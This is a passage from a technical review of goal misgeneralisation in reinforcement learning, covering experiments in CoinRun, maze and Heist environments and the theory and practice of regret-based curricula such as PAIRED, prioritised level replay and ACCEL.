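The random mover is a rough baseline because it differs from the trained agent in skill as well as in goal. A closer comparison keeps the same agent but makes the coin invisible, so that the agent can touch it only by accident. Shah and colleagues did this and found that their original agent earned nearly the same reward whether or not it could see the coin. Langosco and colleagues also calculated how often an agent would hit an invisible coin, but their agents pursued the wrong goal less often than this baseline predicts, even when every training coin had been at the end. The coin may therefore have attracted those agents somewhat, though not enough to stop them from usually running past it.

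If an agent that ignores coins still touches more than half of the displaced ones, then displacing 2% of coins reduces its training reward by less than 1%. That loss was enough for PPO to correct the behaviour in CoinRun. This doesn't contradict Theorem 1, since training in these runs was apparently precise enough for even a small share of distinguishing levels to matter. The same might not happen if only 0.2% of coins were displaced, or in a game where agents reach the neglected object less often.

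### Running right or running to the wall

The training levels end at a tall wall, so an agent trained on them could have learned either to run right or to go to the wall. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. An agent that had learned to go to the wall should have stopped there or come back to it. Instead, the agent went through and kept moving right in all 114 episodes in which it reached the wall.

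PPO has a second output alongside the policy, called the critic, which predicts the reward still to come. Langosco and colleagues fed the critic 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. Its predictions were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. In the episodes with the permeable wall, the prediction peaked just before the agent passed through the wall, then fell as the agent carried on.

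So one training run had produced two different proxies for the intended goal of reaching the coin. The critic gave the wall a high value, and the policy moved right. Anyone who inspected only the critic would have predicted the wrong behaviour in the levels with the permeable wall. Langosco and colleagues conclude that the policy can pursue the wrong goal even where the critic has learned the true value of each situation. The experiment shows that the two can differ, but it does not include a case where the critic was right.

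### Cheese near the corner

The original mouse experiment had the same outcome as CoinRun. The cheese was always in the top-right corner during training, and when Langosco and colleagues moved it to a random place, the trained mouse ignored it and went to the corner.

Langosco and colleagues then trained mice with the cheese placed anywhere within a region around the corner, varying the region's size from 1 to 16. Mice trained with larger regions did better in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, but the improvement was slow, and mice still relied on location unless the region was quite large. The researchers found this somewhat surprising, because "go to the corner" is no longer a perfect proxy once the cheese can be a few squares away.

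Most of these mazes are distinguishing for the corner goal, so training corrects a mouse that stays in the corner, but it doesn't necessarily teach the mouse to look for cheese everywhere. A mouse with a looser proxy goal, which heads for the area around the corner and then picks up any cheese nearby, would do well in almost every training maze but fail when the cheese is on the other side. This interpretation also fits the intermediate, region-seeking stage that Elliott and colleagues saw in their open grid.

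The contrast with CoinRun, where the last fifth of the level was enough, may come from what the agent sees. In CoinRun the image is centred on the agent, so a coin near the end of a level looks much like a coin in the middle. In the maze game the image shows the whole maze, so a network can rely on the cheese's position in the picture. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but it suggests that the same modest variation in training can be enough in one environment but not in another. For example, Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the region from which the displaced cheese came and found that agents trained on a fixed distribution got a low return whatever the region's size.

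### A yellow gem or a red line

In a third experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line that appeared at random places in the maze. They then replaced the line with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, so the agent had to choose between the right colour and the right shape. Each object was placed at random, so position can't explain the agent's choice.

The agent went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding mazes where it had to cross the red line to reach the gem. The sampling error is about plus or minus six percentage points, so the preference is clear. Whether this preference counts as a mistake depends on what the designer wanted. If the designer wanted the agent to collect lines, α was 0, as in Brown and Young's experiments, and the agent had no evidence favouring shape over colour.

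*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a repeat of this experiment with more objects and colours. A newly trained agent again preferred the yellow gem to the red line. The gem and the yellow line were slightly different shades, so the network was already treating two different yellows as the same colour. In the study's maze version of the invisible-coin test, the agent stepped on an object it could not see about 20% of the time on its way to a yellow line. Accidental contact is therefore common in mazes too, but far too rare to account for a preference of 89%.

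### Keys and chests

In the experiments so far, an agent could collect the full reward in training by following the proxy. Langosco and colleagues also wanted a case in which the proxy is a useful step towards the reward. They adapted Heist, another Procgen maze game, to include keys and chests. An agent picks up a key by walking over it, and uses up one key to open each chest it reaches. Only opening chests earns reward.

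The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key the agent found could open a chest. The test levels had the reverse ratio, so half of the keys were useless. The rules and the reward stayed the same.

The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, which delayed the remaining reward and so lowered the discounted return. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, shown in the top-right corner of the screen, instead of opening the remaining chests. Langosco and colleagues describe the learned goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. One reason they suggest is that keys are the denser proxy.

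The inventory episodes suggest that the agent was responding to the look of a key, whether or not it could use the key. The evidence for this experiment is mainly a description of typical behaviour, which is less precise than the counts for the wall and the gem. Unlike in the other experiments, the designer had not fixed the position or colour of anything. The ratio of keys to chests was enough to hide whether the agent had learned to collect keys or to open chests.

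### Situations that come up only later in an episode

A training distribution can also leave out situations because its episodes end too early. Shah and colleagues built a game on a 14 × 14 grid with five apples, five shields and five monsters. The agent gets +1 for each apple and −1 when a monster catches it, unless it is carrying a shield, in which case the monster and the shield both disappear. The monsters chase the agent and sometimes move twice in a turn, so it can't simply outrun them. A good player collects shields while monsters remain and switches to apples once they are gone.

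One group of agents trained on episodes of 25 steps and others on episodes of 100 or 200 steps. All of them were tested for 200 steps. Monsters nearly always remain during the first 25 steps, so "always prefer shields" and "prefer shields while there are monsters" produce much the same behaviour. In the longer test, trained agents often destroyed every monster. The 25-step agents then kept collecting shields that were no longer useful, and gathered fewer apples than the 200-step agents. The 100-step agents had encountered boards without monsters in training and behaved almost identically to the 200-step agents.

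In one sense, the agents trained on short episodes had all the information they needed, since apples had earned them reward and shields never had. But training only compares the returns of the policies it tries, and within 25 steps, valuing shields too highly lowers the return very little. These agents still collected some apples after the monsters were gone, so their behaviour lay between the intended goal and the extreme version of the wrong one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' definitions, which sort levels into two classes for a given proxy, don't directly describe such intermediate goals.

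Shah and colleagues point out that they designed many of their examples to show the failure, so the examples are weak evidence of how often it happens by itself. The same is true of the modified coins, cheese and chests. However, one of Shah and colleagues' examples used an agent that other researchers had built for another purpose, to learn by watching others. It moved through a simulated three-dimensional world with obstacles and had to visit coloured spheres in an order it didn't know at first. It earned a reward for visiting the next correct sphere and a penalty for visiting a wrong one. In training, a partner that knew the order often led the way for part of the episode, and the agent learned to follow it and remember the route.

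At test time, Shah and colleagues gave the agent a partner that always went to a wrong sphere. The agent followed this partner past the obstacles, incurred repeated penalties, and scored far worse than a random policy. Its observations included its past rewards, so it had the information it needed to notice that something was wrong. But none of its training partners had ever led it to a wrong sphere, so it had never had a reason to stop following one. The agent's developers proposed training it with a wider range of partners so that it would learn whom to follow.

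## Which levels to train on: average return, worst-case return, regret and learnability

In CoinRun and the shield game, the wrong goal mostly went away once training included more of the right levels, such as a few displaced coins or longer episodes. The researchers knew which levels to add because they had set up the failure themselves. A designer who doesn't know which proxy an agent might pick up needs a more general rule for choosing levels, one that relies only on how the agent does in each level and how well it could do. Four rules matter here:

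- **Average return:** draw levels with fixed probabilities, however the agent does in them.
- **Worst-case return:** choose the levels where the agent's return is lowest.
- **Regret:** choose the levels where the agent's return is furthest below the best possible.
- **Learnability:** choose the levels that the agent solves about half the time.

### The four rules applied to four mazes

The regret of a policy π in level θ is the best expected return possible there minus the return the policy gets:

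$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

Returns here come from the true goal. Learnability is p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate in the level.

An invented example shows how much the rules can differ. A mouse that nearly always runs to the corner faces four mazes. To keep the numbers simple, it gets a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese, however long it takes, and 0 otherwise.

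| Maze | Best possible return | Mouse's return | Regret | Learnability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved: cheese in the corner, easy route | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Distinguishing: cheese far from the corner | 1 | 0.02 | 0.98 | about 0.02 |
| Half-solved: cheese in the corner, difficult route | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Unsolvable: no route to the cheese | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Worst-case return selects the unsolvable maze, because its return of 0 is the lowest in the table. Regret selects the distinguishing maze, and learnability selects the half-solved one. Average return does not favour any maze, so how often the distinguishing maze appears depends only on its probability under the fixed distribution, perhaps once in a thousand episodes.

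Of these four mazes, only the one that distinguishes the cheese from the corner can correct the mouse's goal, because practice in the half-solved maze helps the mouse reach the corner as much as it helps it reach the cheese.

### Choosing a policy without knowing the probabilities

Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, connected such rules to the older decision-theory problem of choosing an action when you know which situations are possible but not how probable each one is. In reinforcement learning, the action is the choice of a policy and the situation is the level the policy will face.

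Three of the four rules correspond to classical answers to this problem. Laplace's principle of insufficient reason is to treat all possibilities as equally likely, which corresponds to sampling levels uniformly. Abraham Wald's maximin rule is to choose the action whose worst outcome is best. Leonard Savage's minimax regret rule, which Dennis and colleagues trace to a 1951 paper, is to choose the action whose largest regret is smallest.

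Dennis and colleagues prove that, when the environment is finite, almost any sensible decision rule for ranking policies is equivalent to ranking them by average return on some level distribution, provided that the distribution may depend on the policy. To be sensible, a rule need only treat policies with the same certain outcome as equal and never rank a policy above one whose worst outcome is better than the first policy's best. In theory, then, choosing how to select levels amounts to choosing a decision rule.

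They also give small examples where the older rules choose badly. Suppose there are two levels. Policy A scores 0 in both, while policy B scores 100 in one and −1 in the other. The maximin rule chooses A, giving up 100 points in one level to save one point in the other. The largest regret is 100 for A and 1 for B, so minimax regret chooses B.

One example against average return has five levels, in which a score of 75 or more counts as a success. A cautious policy scores 75 in every level. Five risky policies each score 100 in four levels and 0 in the fifth, and each fails in a different level. If the levels are equally likely, every risky policy averages 80 and so beats the cautious one, despite failing in one level. Under any other probabilities, at least one risky policy still averages 80 or more, because the mean of the five policies' averages is always 80. Each risky policy has a maximum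 regret of 100, compared with 25 for the cautious policy.

The corner mouse resembles a risky policy, since its high average hides complete failure in some mazes. Dennis and colleagues show that minimax regret avoids this whenever success and failure are clearly separated. Their result needs two conditions:

1. The gap between the worst success and the best failure is larger than the spread of returns among successes, and larger than the spread among failures.
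2. Some policy succeeds in every level where success is possible.

Under these conditions, every policy that minimises the largest regret succeeds wherever success is possible. In every level, the policy from the second condition achieves an outcome in the same class as the best possible one, so its regret is always smaller than the gap. A policy that fails in a solvable level has a regret of at least the gap there, so it cannot minimise the largest regret.

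The mouse's mazes meet both conditions. The slowest success within the step limit earns about 0.88 and every failure earns 0, so the gap between success and failure is about 0.88 and the spread among successes is about 0.12. Because the mouse sees the whole maze, a single policy can solve every solvable maze.

### Worst-case return rewards impossible levels

Maximising worst-case return can fail to prevent goal misgeneralisation when some of the available levels are unsolvable. A mouse that ignores the cheese gets a low return in distinguishing mazes, but in a maze with no route to the cheese, every policy gets 0. If such mazes are available, every policy has a worst-case return of 0, so a mouse that seeks the cheese, one that runs to the corner and one that never moves all tie for best. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a more general result. If the adversary can choose levels where even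 the best return is low, a policy can be optimal for the worst-case objective while doing little better than that low return in all other levels.

Removing the unsolvable mazes would only partly fix this. If the hardest remaining maze allows a return of 0.9, a mouse trained to maximise worst-case return gains nothing by doing better than 0.9 in any other maze. It could take a hundred steps to reach cheese two squares away and still be optimal. If every level had the same best return, regret and worst-case return would rank the levels identically, so the two rules differ only because the best achievable return varies between levels.

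Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested worst-case return in training. In three adaptive curricula that normally keep high-regret levels in a buffer, they replaced the regret estimate with the negative of the agent's latest average return. The buffers quickly filled with levels where the agent scored zero. For most training distributions in the mouse environment, about 80% of the mazes in the buffer were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of the mazes from the corner generator. The buffer's share of unsolvable mazes fell towards 50% as the generator produced more mazes with the cheese in other positions, which walls cut off less often.

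Besides pursuing the wrong goal, the resulting agents performed badly even in non-distinguishing levels, which agents trained on a fixed distribution handle well. The same happened in the keys-and-chests environment. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suspect that the agents found too little reward in the chosen levels to learn from. The adversary can cause this even with solvable levels, because a solvable maze in which the mouse always fails also has a return of 0, which doesn't show that the mouse could do better.

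Dennis and colleagues had seen similar failures earlier. In one experiment, an adversary built mazes by placing walls, the goal and the agent's starting square. They then tested the agents on difficult layouts made by a person:

| Rule for building training mazes | Success in a labyrinth | Success in a maze |
|---|---|---|
| Random placement | 0% | 0% |
| Lowest return | 10% | 0% |
| Highest estimated regret | 40% | 18% |

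Each figure comes from only 50 trials, ten for each of five training runs, and even the best agents usually failed. In another experiment, an adversary pushed on the joints of a simulated one-legged hopping robot. Dennis and colleagues raised the adversary's maximum force from 10% to 100% of the robot's own strength over 300 rounds of training. At full strength, the adversary that minimised return drove the robot's reward to zero for the rest of training. The regret-based adversary made the task harder but kept it feasible.

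### Regret as a game

Regret extends from a single level to a level distribution by averaging:

$$G(\pi;\Lambda) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\Lambda}\big[G(\pi;\theta)\big]$$

Minimax expected regret is then the objective of finding a policy that achieves

$$\min_{\pi}\max_{\Lambda} G(\pi;\Lambda)$$

One can read this formula as a two-player game. The agent chooses a policy, the adversary chooses a level distribution, and the agent's expected regret is the adversary's score. If the mouse runs to the corner, the adversary does best by choosing mazes with the cheese elsewhere. If the mouse learned to go for distant cheese but forgot how to reach the corner, the adversary could switch back to mazes with the cheese there. Unsolvable mazes don't help the adversary, because every policy has zero regret in them.

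A policy's largest regret over all distributions of levels equals its largest regret on any single level. Regret under a distribution is an average over levels, and an average is never larger than its largest term, so the adversary can always do as well by putting all the probability on one level where regret is highest.

The agent's side of the game is ordinary reinforcement learning. Once the adversary has fixed a distribution of levels, the best possible average return on it is constant, so lowering regret is the same as raising average return. The agent can therefore keep training with PPO on the true reward, and only the adversary's objective has to use regret.

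### Theorem 2: small regret everywhere

Real training is approximate here too. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that it finds a policy π whose largest regret is within ε of the smallest achievable:

$$\max_{\Lambda} G(\pi;\Lambda) \le \min_{\pi'}\max_{\Lambda} G(\pi';\Lambda) + \varepsilon$$

By Theorem 2, the average true return of π is then within ε of the best possible on every distribution over the level space, including the one in deployment.

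The proof uses the same policy π\* as the proof of Theorem 1, which is optimal for the true goal in every level and exists because the agent sees the whole level. Its regret is 0 in every level and therefore 0 on every distribution. Regret is never negative, so the smallest achievable value of the largest regret is exactly 0, and the assumption about π reduces to

$$\max_{\Lambda} G(\pi;\Lambda) \le \varepsilon$$

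Now take any distribution Λ, including the one the agent will meet in deployment. The regret of π on Λ can't exceed the maximum, so it is at most ε. Because π\* earns the best return in every level, it also earns the best average:

$$G(\pi;\Lambda) = V(\pi^*;\Lambda) - V(\pi;\Lambda) = \max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\Lambda) - V(\pi;\Lambda) \le \varepsilon$$

This rearranges to V(π; Λ) ≥ max V(π′; Λ) − ε, which is the claim.

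The proof doesn't involve the proxy goal, α, β or C, so the bound holds for every proxy goal, and a designer doesn't need to know which ones exist or how rare the distinguishing levels are. The bound depends on the agent seeing the whole level, and it weakens when the agent sees only part of it.

With ε = 0.01 and α = 0.01, Theorem 1 allowed a mouse that averaged 0.991 in training and 0.1 in deployment. A mouse that meets the condition of Theorem 2 with the same ε loses at most 0.01 in either training or deployment. But that condition is stricter, because ε limits the loss in every level. In Theorem 1 it limits only the average loss, so large losses are acceptable if they are rare.

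### Corollary 3: the condition is also necessary

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, so a policy is within ε of the best average return on every level distribution if and only if it is within ε of minimax expected regret.

Theorem 2 gives one direction. For the other, suppose a policy's return is within ε of the best possible return on every distribution. Its regret is then at most ε on each distribution, so its largest regret is at most ε. Since no policy can have a largest regret below 0, this policy's largest regret is within ε of the minimum.

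This makes minimax expected regret the right target for anyone who wants protection against every possible shift between the available levels. An adversarial method isn't the only way to reach this target, since training on a fixed distribution might happen to produce a policy with low regret everywhere. A designer who cares about only one deployment distribution can accept a weaker guarantee, because a policy can do well there and still have high regret in levels that never come up. The protection also covers only distributions over a given set of levels. If the cheese is yellow in all of them, low regret in all of them doesn't show that the policy will do well in a maze with white cheese.

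### What training would have to achieve

The proof of Theorem 2 is short because its assumption, that regret is small in every level, is very close to its conclusion, that the agent does well in every level. The difficult part is finding a policy with small regret in every level, and the theorem doesn't show that any training method finds one.

The assumption is demanding even in a toy environment. If the mouse gets stuck in one solvable maze, out of the enormous number it could meet, its regret there is at least 0.88, and it no longer satisfies the condition for ε = 0.01. Training a neural network to this standard seems infeasible, as does checking that one has reached it. More realistically, searching for high regret might find the common kinds of failure and leave only scattered ones.

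Abdel Sadek and colleagues also allow for an imperfect adversary. Suppose training ends with a policy π and a distribution Λ such that

- the average return of π on Λ is within ε of the best possible, and
- its regret on Λ is within δ of the largest regret it has on any distribution.

The regret of π on Λ is then at most ε, so its regret anywhere is at most ε + δ. By the argument of Theorem 2, its average return is within ε + δ of the best on every distribution.

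The agent must learn the levels it is given, and the adversary must find levels where the agent's regret is nearly as high as on any level that exists. Suppose a mouse has learned to reach the corner perfectly, and the adversary can offer only mazes with the cheese in the corner. The mouse has no regret on those mazes, so ε is 0. But its regret would be close to 1 in some maze the adversary can't offer, so δ is close to 1 and the guarantee is vacuous. Neither player can do better with the mazes available, even though the mouse has learned to seek the corner instead of the cheese.

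### Learnability and levels the agent never solves

High regret shows how much an agent could gain in a level, but not how easily it can learn to gain it. Learnability tries to take both into account. Tzannetos and co-authors proposed the underlying score in *Proximal Curriculum for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2023):

$$p\,(p^* - p)$$

where p\* is the highest success rate any policy can reach. The second factor is the agent's regret, measured in success rate, so the score is success rate times regret. When the level is fully solvable, p\* is 1 and the score becomes p(1 − p).

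*No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) justifies the formula p(1 − p) for tasks where only reaching the goal earns a reward. Here p is the chance that an attempt gives the agent a success to learn from, and 1 − p is the room for improvement, so their product is a rough measure of expected improvement. The product is also the variance of an outcome that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so it measures how inconsistent the agent is. The paper also cites Tzannetos and co-authors, who showed for two simple learning settings that choosing the level with the highest score at each step gives the largest expected immediate improvement.

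A learner with one parameter shows how such a result can arise. Suppose its success rate p depends on the parameter x through the logistic curve p = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which has slope p(1 − p). The same small step in x then raises the success rate about 13 times as much at p = 0.5 as at p = 0.02.

So there is a good case for using learnability when the aim is to gain skill quickly. Mitsides, Faldor and Cully (2026), in *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, used it to select levels for the game Craftax, with a language model writing the code of new levels. Rutherford and colleagues found that regret works well where they could calculate it exactly, and they criticise the estimates people use elsewhere rather than regret itself.

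The factor p in learnability causes a problem when an agent has the wrong goal. The corner mouse has a low success rate on distinguishing mazes because it goes somewhere else, even though it may be able to reach the cheese. Learnability therefore gives these mazes the same low score as mazes that are too hard. Mitsides and colleagues met a related difficulty in Craftax, which rewards simple things such as eating and collecting resources. Agents pursued those rewards and neglected the goal that a generated level was meant to teach, so the level looked too difficult. To fix this, the researchers added a bonus for completing the level's goal, set to at least twice the agent's recent average return in the main game.

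Regret distinguishes a maze that the mouse could solve but doesn't from an impossible one, but there is still a good argument for learnability. If the mouse never reaches the cheese in a solvable maze, no attempt there earns a reward, whichever rule selected the maze. Regret stays near 1, so a regret-based curriculum may replay the maze repeatedly without giving the algorithm a single successful action to reinforce.

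Regret therefore helps only where exploration sometimes succeeds, even if rarely. If α = 0.001, a full run of roughly 6,100 batches of 256 mazes on the fixed distribution contains about 1,560 distinguishing mazes. A mouse with a 2% success rate in those mazes would reach the cheese in about 31 of them if its behaviour stayed the same. If a regret-based curriculum filled half of each batch with distinguishing mazes, the mouse would succeed in two or three per batch and reach 31 successes in about 12 batches. If its success rate were exactly zero, the larger share of distinguishing mazes would not help.

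Selecting mazes by learnability may also eventually lead to training on the distinguishing ones. Once the mouse solves the half-solved maze more than 98% of the time, that maze scores below the distinguishing one. The delay depends on how many other half-solved mazes the generator supplies. Some distinguishing mazes may even score highly from the start. If the cheese lies a few squares from the corner, the mouse might run into it on half of its trips, and training on such mazes could teach it to reach cheese progressively further away. Abdel Sadek and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that nobody had studied learnability as a remedy for goal misgeneralisation, so whether this happens in practice is an open question.

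## How adaptive curricula find and replay levels

A regret rule favours the maze with the cheese far from the corner only if an algorithm generates that maze, detects that the mouse does badly in it, and replays it. No algorithm can try every wall layout, so the source of candidate levels determines which ones the agent will never train on. Methods differ mainly in this source, which may be adjustable ranges, a trained generator, random sampling, small changes to earlier levels or, most recently, programs written by a language model.

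### Widening the ranges as the agent improves

Automatic domain randomisation does not use regret at all. OpenAI introduced it in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) to train a robot hand in simulation. Each property of the simulator, such as friction or gravity, has a lower and an upper limit. For the hand's control policy, both limits start at the value that engineers had calibrated on the real robot, so at first there is only one level. The algorithm then tests one limit at a time:

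```
repeat:
    pick one property and one of its two limits at random
    set the property to that limit; draw all others from their ranges
    let the agent play, and store its score under that limit
    once the limit has enough scores, average and clear them:
        average above the upper threshold: move the limit outwards
        average below the lower threshold: move the limit inwards
```

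Between tests, the agent trains on levels with every property drawn from its current range. The score is the number of goals the hand reaches in an episode. The designers set both score thresholds, and the rule doesn't compare the agent's score with the best it could have achieved. An impossible setting does no lasting harm, because low scores narrow the range again.

The OpenAI researchers wanted the agent to solve an easy version first, and they wanted to stop tuning dozens of ranges by hand. They also hoped that an agent with memory might learn to adapt while it acts if the simulators varied too much for a network to memorise a solution to each.

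A search for regret moves towards levels where the agent fails, whereas this rule stops widening a property's range when the agent starts to fail at its limit. Suppose the cheese's distance from the corner were one of the properties. A mouse that always runs to the corner would do well at distance 0, so the limit would move out by a square or two. The mouse would start to fail there, and the range would stop growing until it learned to fetch the cheese. This might be a good curriculum, but it depends on the designer having thought of varying the distance. The algorithm also draws each property independently. If the agent fails only when three properties are all in the top tenth of their ranges, just one level in a thousand will have that combination, however badly the agent does on those levels.

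### PAIRED: a generator and two agents

Dennis and colleagues trained a neural network to build the levels in a method called PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design). The protagonist is the agent that the designer wants to train. The best possible return in a newly built maze is unknown, so PAIRED substitutes the return of a second agent, the antagonist.

```
repeat:
    the generator builds a level
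    the protagonist and the antagonist each play it several times
    gap = antagonist's best return − protagonist's average return
    update the protagonist to lower the gap
    update the antagonist and the generator to raise the gap
```

In the maze experiments, the generator places one object per step. Its input is the grid built so far, plus random numbers that let it build a different maze each time. All three networks learn by PPO.

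If no route leads to the goal, both agents get a return of 0, and so the generator's reward is 0. Its reward is highest for easy mazes that the protagonist fails, because the antagonist's return is higher when it reaches the goal quickly. Once the protagonist can solve an easy maze, the gap between the two agents' returns closes and the generator has to find a harder one. In Dennis and colleagues' runs, the mazes gained blocks and longer routes as training went on, and the protagonists learned to solve longer mazes than agents trained on random ones.

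The theory behind PAIRED assumes a Nash equilibrium, where no player can do better by changing only its own strategy. Dennis and colleagues prove that the protagonist then has the smallest achievable maximum regret if the generator and the antagonist jointly play the best response to it. The proof treats these two as a single player whose gain is the protagonist's loss, so the minimax theorem for two-player games applies. Without this coordination, the equilibrium guarantees only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist in every level.

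The weaker result is of little use when both agents have the same fault. If both run to the corner, the gap is 0 in a maze with the cheese elsewhere, and the generator gets no reward for building similar mazes. PAIRED can therefore overlook any level that neither agent solves, including levels that a better agent could solve. It also can't build anything that the generator's actions don't allow, such as a maze with 40 blocks when the limit is 25. The generator is hard to train because it places dozens of objects before it receives a single score, and nothing guarantees that the three networks will reach an equilibrium.

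PAIRED beat random placement in the hand-made test mazes, but Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021) point out in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* that the random mazes had a budget of 25 blocks, half of what PAIRED's generator could place. When they gave both methods 50 blocks, random placement did better. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023) later improved PAIRED with changes that include a bonus for keeping the generator's and the agents' choices more random. It reports results comparable to those of replay methods in mazes, car racing and a walking task.

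### Prioritised level replay

It may be enough for an adaptive curriculum to run an ordinary generator and record the levels worth revisiting. *Prioritized Level Replay* (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2020) requires only a label for each level, such as its seed, and a simulator that can load a level from its label. The algorithm doesn't inspect what a level contains.

```
repeat:
    either draw a level the agent has not yet seen,
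    or draw a stored level, according to its score and its age
    let the agent play it and update the policy
    store the level's new score and the time of play
```

The score is the average size of the critic's errors during the episode. In a level where the agent always fails, the critic soon learns to predict 0, so the error is small. In a level that the agent is beginning to solve, returns keep changing, so the error is larger. A high score is a rough sign that the agent has something to learn from the level, but it isn't the same as regret.

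The algorithm replays level i with probability

$$(1-\rho)\,\frac{(1/\text{rank}_i)^{1/\beta}}{\sum_j (1/\text{rank}_j)^{1/\beta}} \;+\; \rho\,\frac{c-C_i}{\sum_j (c-C_j)}$$

The level with the highest score has rank 1. Here c is the number of episodes so far and C_i is the episode in which level i was last played, so the second term favours the levels played least recently. The parameter β sets how strongly the first term favours high scores, and ρ is the weight of the second term.

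With the settings for the Procgen games, β = ρ = 0.1, the first term gives the second-ranked level only 1/1,024 of the top level's weight, so the top level takes about 90% of replays until its score drops. Nearly all other replays come from the second term, which refreshes scores that date from an earlier version of the policy. This may explain why Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel found gains only when they used both terms.

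*Prioritized Level Replay* reports training on 200 levels of each Procgen game for 25 million steps, with ten runs per method. With prioritised replay, the average return on new levels was 128% of what the same agent achieved when all training levels were equally likely. The improvement was statistically significant in ten of the 16 games. In BigFish the test score rose from 3.7 to 10.9, but in Maze it stayed at 5.5, and in CoinRun and Heist it barely changed. A competing method that altered the images the agent saw reached 130%, and the two combined reached 176%, a record for this benchmark at the time.

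On one set of obstructed grid mazes, training on 6,000 levels with prioritised replay gave better test results than sampling uniformly from all roughly four billion available levels. These results come from only three training runs.

With a fixed training set of 200 levels, replay changes only how often the agent sees each one. When a generator can supply unlimited levels, the algorithm keeps a level buffer of fixed size. Once the buffer is full, a new level replaces the stored level with the lowest replay probability if the new level has a higher score. Suppose one maze in a thousand has its cheese away from the corner, and the generator supplies 100,000 new mazes during training. The algorithm then scores about 100 of these rare mazes and can replay the high-scoring ones many times. The buffer cannot contain such a maze if the generator always puts the cheese in the corner.

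The replay rule remained in use after the benchmark record was beaten. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) uses the same mixture of score and waiting time, and also varies the length of episodes in new levels.

### Updating the policy only on replayed levels

In the original algorithm, the agent also learns from the new levels that the generator draws at random. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues changed this so that new levels only receive a score:

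```
repeat:
    with probability 1 − p:
        draw a new level from the generator
        let the agent play it without updating the policy
    otherwise:
        draw a level from the buffer
        let the agent play it and update the policy
    score the level and offer it to the buffer
```

The robust version of the algorithm helps, which is surprising because the agent learns from less data. The proposed explanation is that the original algorithm has two teachers, one that picks levels for their regret and one that picks them at random. An agent that learns from both may settle on a policy that does well on random levels but has a higher maximum regret.

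They prove this with an example, given here with specific numbers. The agent can't see which level it is in, and there are very many "other" levels.

| Policy | Return in level 1 | Return in level 2 | Return in every other level |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0.52 | 0 | 0.26 |
| D | 0 | 0.52 | 0.26 |

An agent that picks A or B by tossing a coin has a maximum regret of 0.5, the lowest achievable. A teacher that selects levels for high regret will choose levels 1 and 2 equally often. On those two levels, A and B average 0.5 while C and D average 0.26, so switching to C or D would lower the agent's average.

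If half of the training levels come from the random generator, which nearly always draws one of the other levels, A and B average 0.25 overall and C and D average 0.26. The agent therefore chooses C or D, and if it picks each with equal probability, its regret in levels 1 and 2 is 0.74.

If a share p of training comes from the regret-based teacher and returns lie between 0 and 1, the agent's maximum regret at equilibrium exceeds the lowest achievable value by at most 2(1 − p). For p = 0.9 the excess is at most 0.2. For p = 0.5 the bound is 1, which is uninformative because the excess can never be larger than 1. When random levels no longer update the policy, the excess is 0.

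This conflict arises only when no single policy is best in every level. One policy can solve all of the mouse's mazes, so in theory the two versions should end up equally good, although a real network with limited training may still do worse on some mazes to do better on others. The proof also assumes that the scores are true regrets and that training reaches an equilibrium. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues say they do not prove that it will reach one.

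The methods were compared in mazes where the agent sees only its immediate surroundings. Each training maze had up to 25 blocks, and each method had ten runs of 250 million steps. The average return over eight unfamiliar test mazes was 0.4 for domain randomisation, 0.2 for PAIRED, 0.5 for the original replay method and 0.6 for the robust one. Because the robust version made only half as many updates in that time, it was also run for 500 million steps. It then reached 0.7, a statistically significant gain over the original replay method. REPAIRED, which fills the replay buffers with levels from PAIRED's generator, scored 0.4, better than PAIRED alone but no better than domain randomisation.

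Sampling levels at random and replaying selected ones therefore worked better than training a generator to produce them. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues suggest that regret in these mazes may depend on only a few features, which random sampling often produces, and that a learned generator adapts slowly to a changing agent. However, the ranking of the methods depends on which random mazes are used. When the mazes had 50 blocks, agents trained with domain randomisation or any of the replay methods could solve almost every test maze after about 500 million steps, which left little for a curriculum to improve.

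In a car-racing game, the robust version also beat the original on 20 tracks modelled on Formula One circuits, after half as many training updates. The generator defined each training track by at most 12 control points, too few to reproduce any of these circuits. An agent can therefore do well on levels that its curriculum could not have included.

### ACCEL: editing the levels in the buffer

Random sampling rarely produces a maze with long corridors and dead ends, and replay can't extend a promising maze. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) adds an editing step, in a method called ACCEL (Adversarially Compounding Complexity by Editing Levels).

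```
repeat:
    with a small probability:
        draw a new level and score it without updating the policy
    otherwise:
        draw a level from the buffer, play it and update the policy
        edit a copy of the level
        score the copy without updating the policy
    keep scored levels in the buffer if their scores are high enough
```

In the maze experiments, an edit makes five random changes, each adding or removing a block or moving the goal. The method assumes that a maze slightly different from a high-regret maze is likely to have high regret too. Small changes then accumulate over repeated rounds of editing and selection. In one family of mazes, an agent saved after 5,000 updates could solve the 27th generation, but only agents saved after 15,000 updates or more did well on the 63rd.

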